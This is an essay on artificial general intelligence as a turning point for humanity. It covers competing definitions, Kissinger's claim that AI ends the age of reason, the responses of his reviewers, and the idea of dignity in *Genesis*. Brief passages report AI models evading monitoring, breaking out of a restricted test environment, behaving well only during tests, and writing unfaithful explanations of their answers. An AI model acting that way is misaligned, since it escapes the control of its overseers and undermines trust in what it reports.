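# Artificial general intelligence as a turning point for humanity: philosophical and religious accounts and their critics

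## What it means to call artificial general intelligence a turning point

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, such as reasoning, writing, planning and learning new skills. To call it a turning point is to claim that its arrival would divide human history into a before and an after, and that choices people make now will decide what follows. Mathematicians and science-fiction authors began making the first claim in the 1960s to a small audience, and a growing number of writers have made it since. Since about 2018, a former US secretary of state, the heads of large AI companies and the Vatican have taken up the subject, and many of these newer participants add the second claim.

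Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is called a turning point, but it has no generally accepted definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) says in its opening sentence that AGI may become the most significant technology in human history, but that the term is "frustratingly nebulous".

### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

OpenAI has published two definitions of AGI that do not quite match. Its charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", while *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans". Payroll data could in principle show whether a system meets the charter's definition, but "smarter" has no comparable measure. Surveys of experts often ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", which *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario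 Analysis* (2026) explains as the ability to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Outperforming people at most work is much harder than matching a typical person at it, so the same forecaster could give dates for "AGI" that are years apart, depending on the definition. The same analysis attributes much of the apparent disagreement about dates to such differences in definition.

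Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes it as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The *Statement on Superintelligence* from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, refers to systems that significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. The institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, uses "most" instead of "essentially all". That wording is quite close to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, except that it compares AI with the best human in each field rather than with humans in general.

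Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims and respect the values that people intend. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that powerful systems must stay "aligned with human intent". This involves both the engineering problem of getting a system to do what its operator wants and the moral problem of deciding whose wants count. A system that faithfully carried out a dictator's instructions would solve only the engineering problem.

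### Why there is no agreed test

The lack of an agreed test for AGI became news in September 2026, when OpenAI released a model named GPT-6 Astra. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. Within a week Jensen Huang, who runs the chip-maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, and that no generally accepted empirical test exists. Brockman described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when asked whether his statement was a formal declaration, according to The New Stack, a trade publication quoted by Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. The term once had legal force as a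 trigger in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but Siegler, a technology columnist, concludes that it is now a marketing term.

Vested interest explains some of the confusion over definitions. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that many definitions come from the companies selling the systems, and that each company tends to base its definition on what its own best model can do. But "human-level" would be hard to define even if the companies had nothing to gain, because people differ in schooling, culture and the tools available to them. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that there is no standard list of tasks, no agreed way of combining abilities and no fixed allowance of time or computing power. "Human-level" is therefore a social comparison and cannot serve as a measurement.

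People also confuse how broad a system is with how good it is. Musser explains in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Well-informed people judge much the same systems differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google cares about breadth, and he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig declared in 2023 that AGI was already here. Ben Goertzel, who helped found the field, has used Astra and finds it faster than he is but without a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another pioneer, expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models need.

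*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) likens AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept, a term of praise such as "art" or "democracy" that rivals apply differently while knowing that others do so. Its evidence is a 2023 dispute that began after a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. Both sides largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence. If this comparison is right, better evidence about what machines can do will not settle what counts as AGI, and the dispute may never end.

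The most careful attempt to define AGI comes from Hendrycks and colleagues, who define it as AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in the range and quality of thinking. They use a theory from psychology that divides human cognition into ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory and hearing. Each ability carries 10% of the score, and only 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, and both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those scores are now out of date, but the method is still useful because anyone can check it and dispute its parts. The weighting is the most obvious part to dispute, since simple mental speed counts for as much as reasoning, and a system that could not keep a musical beat would fall short of AGI even if it could prove new theorems.

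Even if people agreed on a test for AGI, they would also have to agree on how to run it. The AGI Society reports that on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that a system must work out without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard testing software and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

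Artificial general intelligence can be a turning point even if no one can say exactly when it arrives. The Industrial Revolution happened, though historians cannot name the year it began. The vagueness is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to write a law or contract that depends on the moment of arrival, or who says that it is only a few years away.

### Four claims

Writers who call AGI a turning point mean different things by it. Some mean a change in how people know things, because people will come to rely on machine conclusions that no person can follow. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, titled a 2018 essay about this change "How the Enlightenment Ends". Others mean a shift in power. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that destabilising advances in AI "could rupture the balance of power" between states.

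On a much longer timescale, AGI can be seen as an event in evolution. In Rozenshtein and Wright's (2026) conversation for the podcast *Scaling Laws*, the journalist Robert Wright calls AI "a whole new kind of intelligence that rivals human intelligence", which would make it a threshold even in the billions of years of life's history. Some people also see a change in humanity's relation to God. In *Building God, Fearing Doom*, Woodward (2026) writes that parts of Silicon Valley see AI as "a vision of salvation, extinction and a future beyond the human". This is a journalist's description of believers rather than their own statement of belief, but Pope Leo XIV takes the matter seriously enough to treat it as a question of idolatry in his encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026).

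The four claims need different evidence. The claim about knowledge could come true with systems well short of AGI, since it requires only that people depend on answers they cannot check. The claim about power depends on who has the technology and how far ahead they are; if every state acquired it in the same month, the balance of power might shift little. Ownership hardly matters to the evolutionary claim. No benchmark bears directly on the claim about God, because a theologian can grant that a machine outperforms everyone alive and still hold that it is an artefact. Establishing one of these claims therefore does not establish the others, though it is easy to treat it as if it did.

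### Three criteria

To judge such claims it helps to have some way of telling a turning point from an ordinary large change. Three criteria seem to capture most of what people mean:

- Scale: how many people the change reaches, and how deeply it alters their lives.
- Irreversibility: whether a society that regretted the change could undo it.
- Dependence on present choices: whether identifiable people, within a few years, hold decisions that fix the long-run result, and could know that they hold them.

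The printing press is a strong example of a turning point in its scale and irreversibility. Johannes Gutenberg was printing in Mainz by about 1450, and by 1500 printers were at work in more than two hundred European towns. No ruler could have recalled the books. Choices did affect how quickly printing spread, and the first Ottoman press for books in Turkish opened only in the 1720s. But nobody in Mainz in 1450 could have known that the Reformation was at stake, or decided whether it would happen.

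The atomic bomb meets all three criteria, with a qualification on irreversibility. States can give up their weapons but not the knowledge of how to make them. South Africa dismantled its arsenal, and the world's stockpile has fallen from roughly 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The bomb is the clearest case of a turning point that depended on present choices, since a handful of governments made the decisions and knew what they were deciding. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today, and treaties and alliances are probably part of the reason.

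Billions of people carry smartphones, which have changed how they spend a large part of the day. Judged by reach alone, the smartphone would be a bigger turning point than the nuclear bomb. But people can give up their phones, at some inconvenience, and schools in many countries have banned them. It is also hard to identify one decisive choice in the smartphone's history, because several firms were already selling phones with email and web browsing before Apple released the iPhone in 2007.

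The smartphone shows that reach alone does not make a technology a turning point. This matters because so much talk about AI is about the size of its effects. Rozenshtein, Wright's interviewer, thinks AI is quite plausibly as important as fire. The printing press was a turning point by any ordinary standard, yet it fails the test of present choices. That test therefore adds a separate requirement, which turns an observation about history into a demand for action. Anyone who also holds the inevitability claim, that AGI will come whatever any society decides, has already given up part of that demand, and can at most say that people still choose how AGI comes and who controls it.

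### The main texts

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, began the modern discussion in 1965. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the idea of a "singularity", a point beyond which machine intelligence makes the future unpredictable, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom analysed what might go wrong. After his essay, Kissinger wrote two books with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. The computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher co-wrote one of them, and Craig Mundie, formerly of Microsoft, co-wrote the other. Schmidt also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* and *A Definition of AGI*, which suggests that the circle of people writing on the subject is small.

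The scientist James Lovelock wrote about the evolutionary theme before Wright. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has written two long essays on the subject. The Vatican's contributions began with a joint appeal in 2020, followed by a doctrinal note in 2025 and then Leo's encyclical. The critics include Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, writing with the philosopher Émile Torres.

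| Year | Author | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | I. J. Good | *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* |
| 1993 | Vernor Vinge | *The Coming Technological Singularity* |
| 2005 | Ray Kurzweil | *The Singularity Is Near* |
| 2010 | Robert Geraci | *Apocalyptic AI* |
| 2014 | Nick Bostrom | *Superintelligence* |
| 2018 | Henry Kissinger | *How the Enlightenment Ends* |
| 2019 | James Lovelock | *Novacene* |
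| 2020 | Pontifical Academy for Life and co-signatories | *Rome Call for AI Ethics* |
| 2021 | Henry Kissinger, Eric Schmidt, Daniel Huttenlocher | *The Age of AI* |
| 2024 | Timnit Gebru, Émile Torres | *The TESCREAL Bundle* |
| 2024 | Dario Amodei | *Machines of Loving Grace* |
| 2024 | Henry Kissinger, Craig Mundie, Eric Schmidt | *Genesis* |
| 2025 | The Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture | *Antiqua et Nova* |
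| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | *Superintelligence Strategy* |
| 2025 | Future of Life Institute | *Statement on Superintelligence* |
| 2026 | Dario Amodei | *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | *Magnifica Humanitas* |
| 2026 | Robert Wright | *The God Test: Artificial Intelligence and Our Coming Cosmic Reckoning* |

### AI and public opinion in late 2026

AI systems have advanced quickly. Astra works directly inside other software. Fried lists laying out a circuit board, building a 3D city scene and drafting a tax return among the tasks OpenAI says it can do. It also helped improve a mathematical result on the gaps between prime numbers. The AGI Society reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, but 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks at a computer's command line. OpenAI has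 also proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The company says a stronger in-house model produced the proof and Astra then formalised and verified it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society wrote on 10 September. Control over these systems has not kept pace. Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI also found Astra harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. In July, the company disclosed that models it was testing had broken out of their restricted test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

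Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. However, a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something that "could potentially" happen while thinking it unlikely. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 86% wanted those companies to meet independent safety standards even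 if that slowed development.

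## Kissinger's claim that AI ends the age of human reason

The claim that AI will change how people know things reached a wide public through Henry Kissinger, who began writing about AI in his nineties with no technical background. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, Kissinger (2018) recalls that he nearly skipped a conference session on AI but stayed because the speaker was describing a program that would soon challenge champions at the board game Go. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *Malcolm and Carolyn Wiener Annual Lecture on Science and Technology* (2021), he added that Eric Schmidt had stood in the doorway and urged him to go back in. The Go program had learned by playing against itself, and Kissinger wondered whether human history might go the way of the Incas, who faced a Spanish culture they could not comprehend.

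### Four texts, 2018 to 2023

Kissinger's first essay gives three reasons for concern. AI may misread instructions because it lacks context, as when Tay, a chatbot meant to be friendly, became racist and sexist. It may change how people think. Go players used to look for strategies they could apply elsewhere in life, whereas the machine plays only to win. It may also reach its goals without being able to explain how, and Kissinger gives this concern the most weight. He writes that every civilisation has made sense of the world in some way, whether through religion, reason, history or ideology, and he asks what will become of human consciousness if AI surpasses its "explanatory power". He wanted a presidential commission of eminent thinkers to work on a national vision.

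Kissinger wrote *The Metamorphosis*, which the Atlantic published in 2019, with Schmidt and Daniel Huttenlocher, and its tone differed from that of his first essay. "This revolution is unstoppable", the three wrote, and attempts to halt it would only cede the future to bolder people. They also corrected Kissinger's earlier claim that AI "establishes its own objectives", denying that it has independently developed intent or goals. *Why Henry Kissinger--or Anyone Else--Shouldn't Fear AI*, a Scientific American blog post replying to the first essay, complains that people generally describe AI imprecisely, and Kissinger's earlier claim deserved that complaint. The correction makes the argument stronger, because a system with no aims of its own can still give answers that nobody can explain. The three compared AI to the oracle at Delphi, whose cryptic messages people had to interpret.

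In *The Age of AI* (2021), Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher went further by suggesting that AI detects parts of reality that people have missed or perhaps cannot detect at all. They also came close to calling its use a duty, writing that once AI outperforms people at a task, failing to apply it, "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", may look "perverse or even negligent". A companion article in the Wall Street Journal, *The Challenge of Being Human in the Age of AI*, stated the thesis that AI will challenge "the primacy of human reason".

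The fullest statement came in 2023, when Kissinger and two co-authors published *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, again in the Wall Street Journal. They argued that Enlightenment science advanced step by step, with each step "testable and teachable", whereas AI starts with the answer and so opens a gap between what people know and what they understand. They thought that a third way of knowing might emerge, neither reason nor faith, and that an apparently omniscient machine might set off a revival of mystical religion. Berkowitz (2023), in *The New Human-Machine World*, reads this as a return to a condition that the Enlightenment had ended, in which knowledge is "humanly unknowable", though it now belongs to an inhuman intelligence instead of God.

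The same essay shows how unreliable ChatGPT was at the time. When the writers asked it for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it gave one real title, with the wrong date, and made up several others that looked convincing. Kissinger died in November 2023. *Genesis*, published a year later, turns to the rules that machines should follow.

### The argument step by step

The authors never set out their argument in order, but together the four texts yield something like this:

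1. Modern societies accept a claim as knowledge because somebody can give reasons for it, which other people can test and teach.
2. AI systems produce reliable results without giving reasons of that kind.
3. Societies will come to rely on those results, because they are useful and because rivals will use them.
4. Authority therefore passes from reasons to output that nobody can explain.
5. No existing philosophy prepares people for this.

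The premise about modern knowledge is true of science as a whole but of almost no individual. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer could not describe the evidence, and rely on people who can. Medicine has also long used treatments that even experts could not explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. The argument therefore requires a weaker premise, that somebody could in principle find the reasons and that scientists treated each mystery as a problem still to be solved. AI would break with that only if the explanations were permanently out of reach, or if people stopped looking for them.

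The step from reliance to authority also needs more argument than Kissinger and his co-authors supply. A person can have a reason to believe an answer or a reason to trust its source. A laboratory that tests an opaque system on 10,000 cases with known answers, and finds it right in 9,900, has good reason to trust the next answer even if it cannot explain it. This is ordinary induction, which eighteenth-century empiricists would have recognised. The 2023 essay partly concedes the point when it says that people will have to justify AI's truths by "entirely different methods".

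But a system can only have a track record where somebody can count its successes. Suppose a government asks a system whether a rival will back down in a crisis. There are few comparable cases, they differ in ways that matter, and nobody can rerun the crisis. Kissinger spent his career on such decisions, and his argument is much more persuasive for them than for chess or X-rays. The 2019 essay applies it to arms control, which has depended on each side knowing roughly what the other has. If AI develops weapons and tactics unknown to an adversary, the adversary's ignorance becomes an advantage that neither side wants to negotiate away.

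Since those essays, language models have learned to write out reasons on request. This only partly answers the complaint that AI cannot explain itself, because the reasons a model writes may not be what produced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, rearranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always labelled "A". The models then chose A more often on new questions, including ones where A was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications that almost never mentioned the pattern. Such an explanation is arguably worse than none, since the reader has no sign that anything is missing.

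### The printing press and Kant

Kissinger compares AI to the printing press, which he credits with letting the search for empirical knowledge replace religious doctrine, so that an Age of Reason gradually took over from an Age of Religion. The 2023 essay, however, argues that printing spread human thought widely and let scholars replicate one another's findings, whereas AI distils an enormous body of text into an answer whose sources nobody can trace.

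Kissinger also contrasts the Enlightenment, which "started with essentially philosophical insights spread by a new technology", with the present age, which has a technology "in search of a guiding philosophy". The dates do not support this contrast very well. Gutenberg was printing about two centuries before what historians usually call the Enlightenment, and early printers sold indulgences, sermons and a manual for hunting witches. The press, too, began without a guiding philosophy, and Europe went through the wars of religion before finding one. This weakens the claim that the present situation is unprecedented, though the precedent is not reassuring about what may happen before a guiding philosophy emerges.

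The philosopher Yuk Hui (2019) argues in *What Begins After the End of the Enlightenment?* that Kissinger misunderstands the relation between the Enlightenment and technology. For Hui, the Enlightenment was a political movement as well as an intellectual one, and modern technology spread its claim to universality around the world. On this view, AI continues the Enlightenment. Hui traces Kissinger's pessimism to the undergraduate thesis Kissinger wrote at Harvard, which dealt partly with Oswald Spengler, the German theorist of Western decline. Kissinger could reply that a movement can spread its tools while losing its central habit of asking for reasons. Hui's objection does more to weaken the claim that AI ends the Enlightenment than the worry that this habit is being lost.

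*The Age of AI* draws on Immanuel Kant, who argued in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that people never know things as they are in themselves, only as the human mind presents them, arranged in space and time and connected by cause and effect. Kissinger and his co-authors say this limit hardly mattered for two hundred years because people had no other means of access to reality, and they suggest that AI is beginning to provide one.

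This is probably a misuse of Kant. AI systems learn from data such as board positions, molecular measurements and camera pixels, which people recorded using their own instruments and concepts. A pattern in such data may be too large or too subtle for anyone to notice, but it still belongs to the world that Kant thought people could experience. In that respect AI extends human observation, as a microscope does, and doesn't reveal things in themselves. The argument from physics is weaker still. Kissinger and his co-authors suggested in 2023 that machine observations might help to fix reality, because observation does so in quantum theory. But if measurement has that effect, an ordinary particle detector has it too, and the machine's intelligence makes no difference.

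In *Artificial Intelligence and Galileo's Telescope* (2021), Marc Rotenberg, a lawyer who works on technology policy, cites a more useful text by Kant, the essay "What Is Enlightenment?" In it, Kant told readers to have the courage to use their own understanding and warned against guardians who judge on their behalf, such as a book that does their thinking or a doctor who decides their diet. Rotenberg uses this against Kissinger and his co-authors, but Kant's warning also describes well what Kissinger feared in 2018. That fear could come true simply because people find it easier not to think, even if AI does not see a hidden reality.

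### What people learned from AlphaZero and halicin

AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess in 2017. Kissinger writes that it received only the basic rules, with no human games to learn from. *Truth From Zero?* (2017), a post on a computer science blog, adds that it also had "copious hardware". According to Crowder (2018), in *Artificial intelligence eats chess computers for lunch*, the program played 44 million games against itself in four hours. It then played Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses, according to Nye (2021) in *Our AI Odyssey*. Some of its moves looked counterintuitive or wrong to experts. Fortune (2018) quotes the former world champion Garry Kasparov as writing that explainability was "still an issue", and that chess coaches would keep their jobs for now.

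Kissinger asked in 2018 whether people could learn such moves once a machine had shown them. Go players seem to have done so. Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves by professional players since 1950 and found that the quality of play rose markedly after AI had beaten the best of them. The evidence from chess is more direct. Schut and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new strategic ideas from AlphaZero's network and used them to teach four grandmasters, all of whom did better on positions of the same type after studying the program's choices. The sample is small, but the result counts against the view that people cannot learn this kind of knowledge from a machine.

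Halicin, an antibiotic that MIT researchers announced in 2020, matters more to the argument because lives may depend on such drugs. *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (Stokes et al., 2020) describes how the researchers trained a model on 2,335 molecules after measuring whether each one stopped *E. coli* from growing. The model then ranked about 6,000 compounds that other researchers had already investigated as drugs. Halicin, once a candidate treatment for diabetes, came out near the top, and it cleared infections in mice. The researchers searched more than 100 million molecules afterwards and found other compounds. Schmidt described the discovery differently at the Council on Foreign Relations, as a search through 100 million compounds in which one network proposed candidates and another graded them.

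Kissinger told the same audience that the scientists knew halicin worked but "didn't know why". This conflates why the model picked the molecule with how the molecule kills bacteria. The model's output did not explain its choice. But Stokes and colleagues used ordinary laboratory methods to study the drug's action and reported in the same paper that it appears to disrupt the difference in acidity across the bacterial membrane, which the cell needs to make energy. As with aspirin, the explanation came after the discovery, but in this case only months later. Members of the same research group later built models that show which parts of a molecule lead to a prediction.

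### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A much harder test came in November 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. As the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. After several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that his own computer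 checks confirmed both.

"ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution" (2023) says that Enlightenment science "accumulated certainties" whereas the new AI "generates cumulative ambiguities". The proof is a clear counterexample, because it is about as certain as anything in mathematics. A sceptic still has to trust the checking program and confirm that the theorem as written in Lean is the one Riemann had in mind. But people wrote the checker and can inspect it, and the statement of the theorem is only a few lines long.

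Whether anyone understands the proof is a separate question. Someone who read one line a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 140 years to finish the original and about eight months to finish the shorter version. One determined person could read the shorter version, and a seminar could do so easily, but they might follow every step without seeing why the theorem is true. Even Alpöge may not have followed the last stages as they happened. He describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

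"Testable and teachable" are therefore separate properties. Mathematicians first encountered this in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check more cases than anyone could go through by hand. Many of their colleagues accepted the result but disliked the proof. By contrast, the proof of the abc conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, that Shinichi Mochizuki posted in 2012 was written by a human, but most number theorists could not follow it. Despite his standing as a mathematician, most still did not accept it years later without an explanation they could understand.

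These cases suggest that mathematicians have not handed authority to unexplained output. The Lean community accepted the Riemann proof because its reasons are public and several independent checks had confirmed them. Accepting it on Claude's word alone would have been foolish. But no person can hold those reasons in mind, and on this point Kissinger's argument holds. This may be temporary. Experts took more than three years to digest Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, which he began posting in 2002, and by early December 2026 the Riemann proof was two weeks old. But if AI produces such proofs faster than people can study them, the backlog could grow without limit, and mathematicians would know more and more theorems while understanding a shrinking share of them.

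Mathematics is also about the easiest field in which to check an answer. A drug takes years of trials to test properly, and nothing like the proof checker Lean exists for advice on whether to go to war.

### The reviewers and the best replies to them

Rotenberg praises Kissinger's 2018 essay but criticizes *The Age of AI* for dropping its warning. He cites Kissinger's prediction that AI would make mistakes faster than people and on a larger scale, and says the book contains nothing like it. In the essay, the prediction is conditional on AI learning exponentially faster than people do. Rotenberg finds the book deterministic, in that it presents AI as advancing whatever anyone does and likens those who refuse it to the Amish. He also doubts that the book's proposal to license AI systems would work, since a clever system could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did when regulators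 measured their emissions.

The journalist Doug Henwood agrees with much of this but calls it "not entirely accurate". His *Intelligence, Artificial and Otherwise* (2021) notes that the book still has outbreaks of "Kissingerian gloom". The 2023 essay is gloomy too, so if Kissinger's co-authors talked him out of his warning, the change did not last. Rotenberg also quotes the "perverse or even negligent" passage without the words "at least as an adjunct to human efforts", which makes the claim sound much more extreme. He takes another sentence, about societies reconciling the changes with their values, to mean that people should adapt to machines, though it can as easily mean the reverse. MIT News summarises a newspaper article in which Kissinger and his two co-authors ask for AI shaped by human values, "including the dignity and moral agency of humans".

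The charge of determinism is harder to answer. That same article calls the advance of AI inevitable, and Kissinger and his co-authors had called it unstoppable two years before the book. They offer little argument for this beyond competition between states and firms. If societies are bound to rely on AI, the national commission they call for would have much less purpose, because it could discuss only the terms of that reliance.

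Henwood himself objects that AI is oversold. He argues that chess and Go are narrow games with fixed rules, so a machine's skill at them may reflect the nature of the games more than the machine's abilities. Driving is far harder, and in 2021 a human driver in Brooklyn had to stop a Tesla from hitting a delivery truck. Henwood had followed AI for decades and had repeatedly seen it fall short of its promise. His driving example is weaker now that driverless taxis carry paying passengers in several American cities. But he also quotes the computer scientist Jonathan Bennett, who fears that people will be convinced AI has superhuman powers and hand over reasoning tasks that it cannot perform. Bennett reaches Kissinger's conclusion without assuming that AI's results are reliable, which makes his version more worrying. Henwood also mentions that Schmidt still owned about 1% of Google's stock, and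 Meredith Whittaker and Lucy Suchman give such interests more weight in their review of the book.

Heimann (2024), in *Wisdom beyond AI doom and acceleration*, attacks the book's central question, "If AI thinks, or approximates thinking, who are we?" He replies that people have bodies and passions as well as reason, and that reason alone has never made anyone marry or fight. He also argues that machine learning does not reason at all, since it only finds patterns in its training data. He concludes that the book is anti-Enlightenment because it treats human worth as something a chess program could threaten.

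Heimann is right that people do not learn who they are by losing at chess. But the argument about knowledge depends only on the practice of asking for reasons before accepting a claim. People who have passions as well as reason can keep up that practice or let it lapse. The argument would also hold if machines could not reason. Kissinger himself wrote that they perform "unprecedented memorization and computation" rather than think, and he feared that people would defer to them anyway. Heimann's account of machine learning also fits badly with Claude's part in a deductive proof that had eluded mathematicians for 167 years. His best point is that whoever persuades the public that human identity is in danger gains the power to propose the remedy.

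Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, was much kinder. He praised the book's "lucidity and wisdom", and had himself tried a text generator that took a few words and produced a plausible false news story about him in under a minute. He objected that the book says too little about how people are to control AI. Kissinger and his co-authors could reply that they were candid about this, since Kissinger told the Council on Foreign Relations that he had not known even the outlines of an answer when they began. The book does make proposals, including professional certification, compliance monitoring, auditing and a national commission, but Nye is right that it says little about how to make them work.

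Nye also observes that Kissinger and his co-authors say little about AGI, and he thinks existing AI already causes enough problems. Their claim about knowledge does not depend on AGI, so this turning point, if it is one, has already begun. It is likely to come field by field, depending on how well the people in each field can check AI's answers.

Nye thinks regulation should be stricter for riskier activities, so that a system that drives cars gets more scrutiny than one that picks videos. He would keep automation away from nuclear weapons altogether. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use them. The promise is hard to verify, but it is some evidence against the premise that societies will rely on AI wherever it performs well, since neither leader made it conditional on how good the machines might become.

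## Human dignity and common morality as rules for machines

In his earlier writing on AI, Kissinger asked what people would still understand once machines answered their questions. His last book, *Genesis*, written with Mundie and Schmidt (2024), considers what machines would need to understand about people. It calls the present a "hinge point of history". According to the former diplomat Mitchell Reiss (2025), in *Time is running out to tackle the dangers posed by AI*, the book gives humanity a decade "at most" to get AI right. *Genesis* proposes human dignity as a value for machines to respect, and in 2025 Mundie proposed a device that would make them respect common morality as well.

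### People like machines, or machines like people

Kissinger and his co-authors think one question must define human strategy: "Will we become more like them, or will they become more like us?" In *Henry Kissinger and His Last Book*, the lawyer Ralph Losey treats this question as the key to their whole book.

One answer is for people to merge with machines. Until now people have shaped their tools to fit human bodies and minds. *Coevolution*, the part of the book on this subject, considers engineering people to fit their tools instead. Brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals directly between the brain and a device, are an early step. A much larger step would be to alter people's genes for working with AI and have their descendants inherit the changes. The other answer is coexistence, in which people stay much as they are and live beside machines that have learned human values.

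The authors prefer coexistence with AI to coevolution. The Washington Times (2024) quotes their fear that genetic redesign would split humanity into lines, "some infinitely more powerful than others", and leave people physically as well as mentally dependent on a "foreign" intelligence. An evangelical critique, All Israel News' *Artificial intelligences may soon become 'principal actors on our planet,' says Kissinger*, accuses them of wanting to become like God by merging with godlike machines. This reverses their preference, although they don't rule out coevolution, which they call a "longer-term project".

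Making machines more like people requires someone to decide which people they should resemble. The paper states that no culture should dictate morality to another, so machines would need different rules for each country and ideally for each user, "within baseline constraints". Those constraints matter because rules that suit each user cannot protect other people from that user. The paper's main candidate for the baseline is dignity.

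### What *Genesis* means by dignity

In *Defining Humanity*, a section of the book's last chapter, Kissinger and his co-authors argue that people need a shared definition of dignity to agree on when AI is violating it, or on whether an AI has come to possess it. They chose dignity partly because treaties and religions already use the word. They begin with Kant, who held that people are capable of moral reasoning and that nobody may use them merely as a means. They extend this in their own definition, which attributes dignity to creatures who are born vulnerable and mortal, who therefore feel insecurity and fear, and who "can and do exercise their freedom" to choose their idea of good over their idea of evil.

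The words "can and do" in *Genesis* make dignity something a person has to earn. *Genesis* acknowledges that this may exclude a patient who is conscious but unresponsive, and suggests that dignity, once earned, might stay with someone who can no longer act. But that does not help a newborn baby, or someone with a severe cognitive disability from birth, who has not yet earned it. Kant grounds dignity in the capacity for moral choice, whatever a person does with it, so even a murderer keeps it. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948) goes further and declares all human beings "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Catholic teaching also includes everyone, because it holds that God made every person in his image. *Genesis* relies on the wide acceptance of such texts but drops the idea that made them widely acceptable, that people have dignity without having to earn it.

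The paper argues that AI probably cannot have dignity under its definition. AI systems are not born and do not die, they feel no fear, and they have no inclinations of their own that would make an idea of good or evil "theirs". People should treat them as they treat literary characters, however lifelike the systems seem. Hamlet cannot feel his stomach turn or make a new choice, because he is a combination of words, "trapped inside his play".

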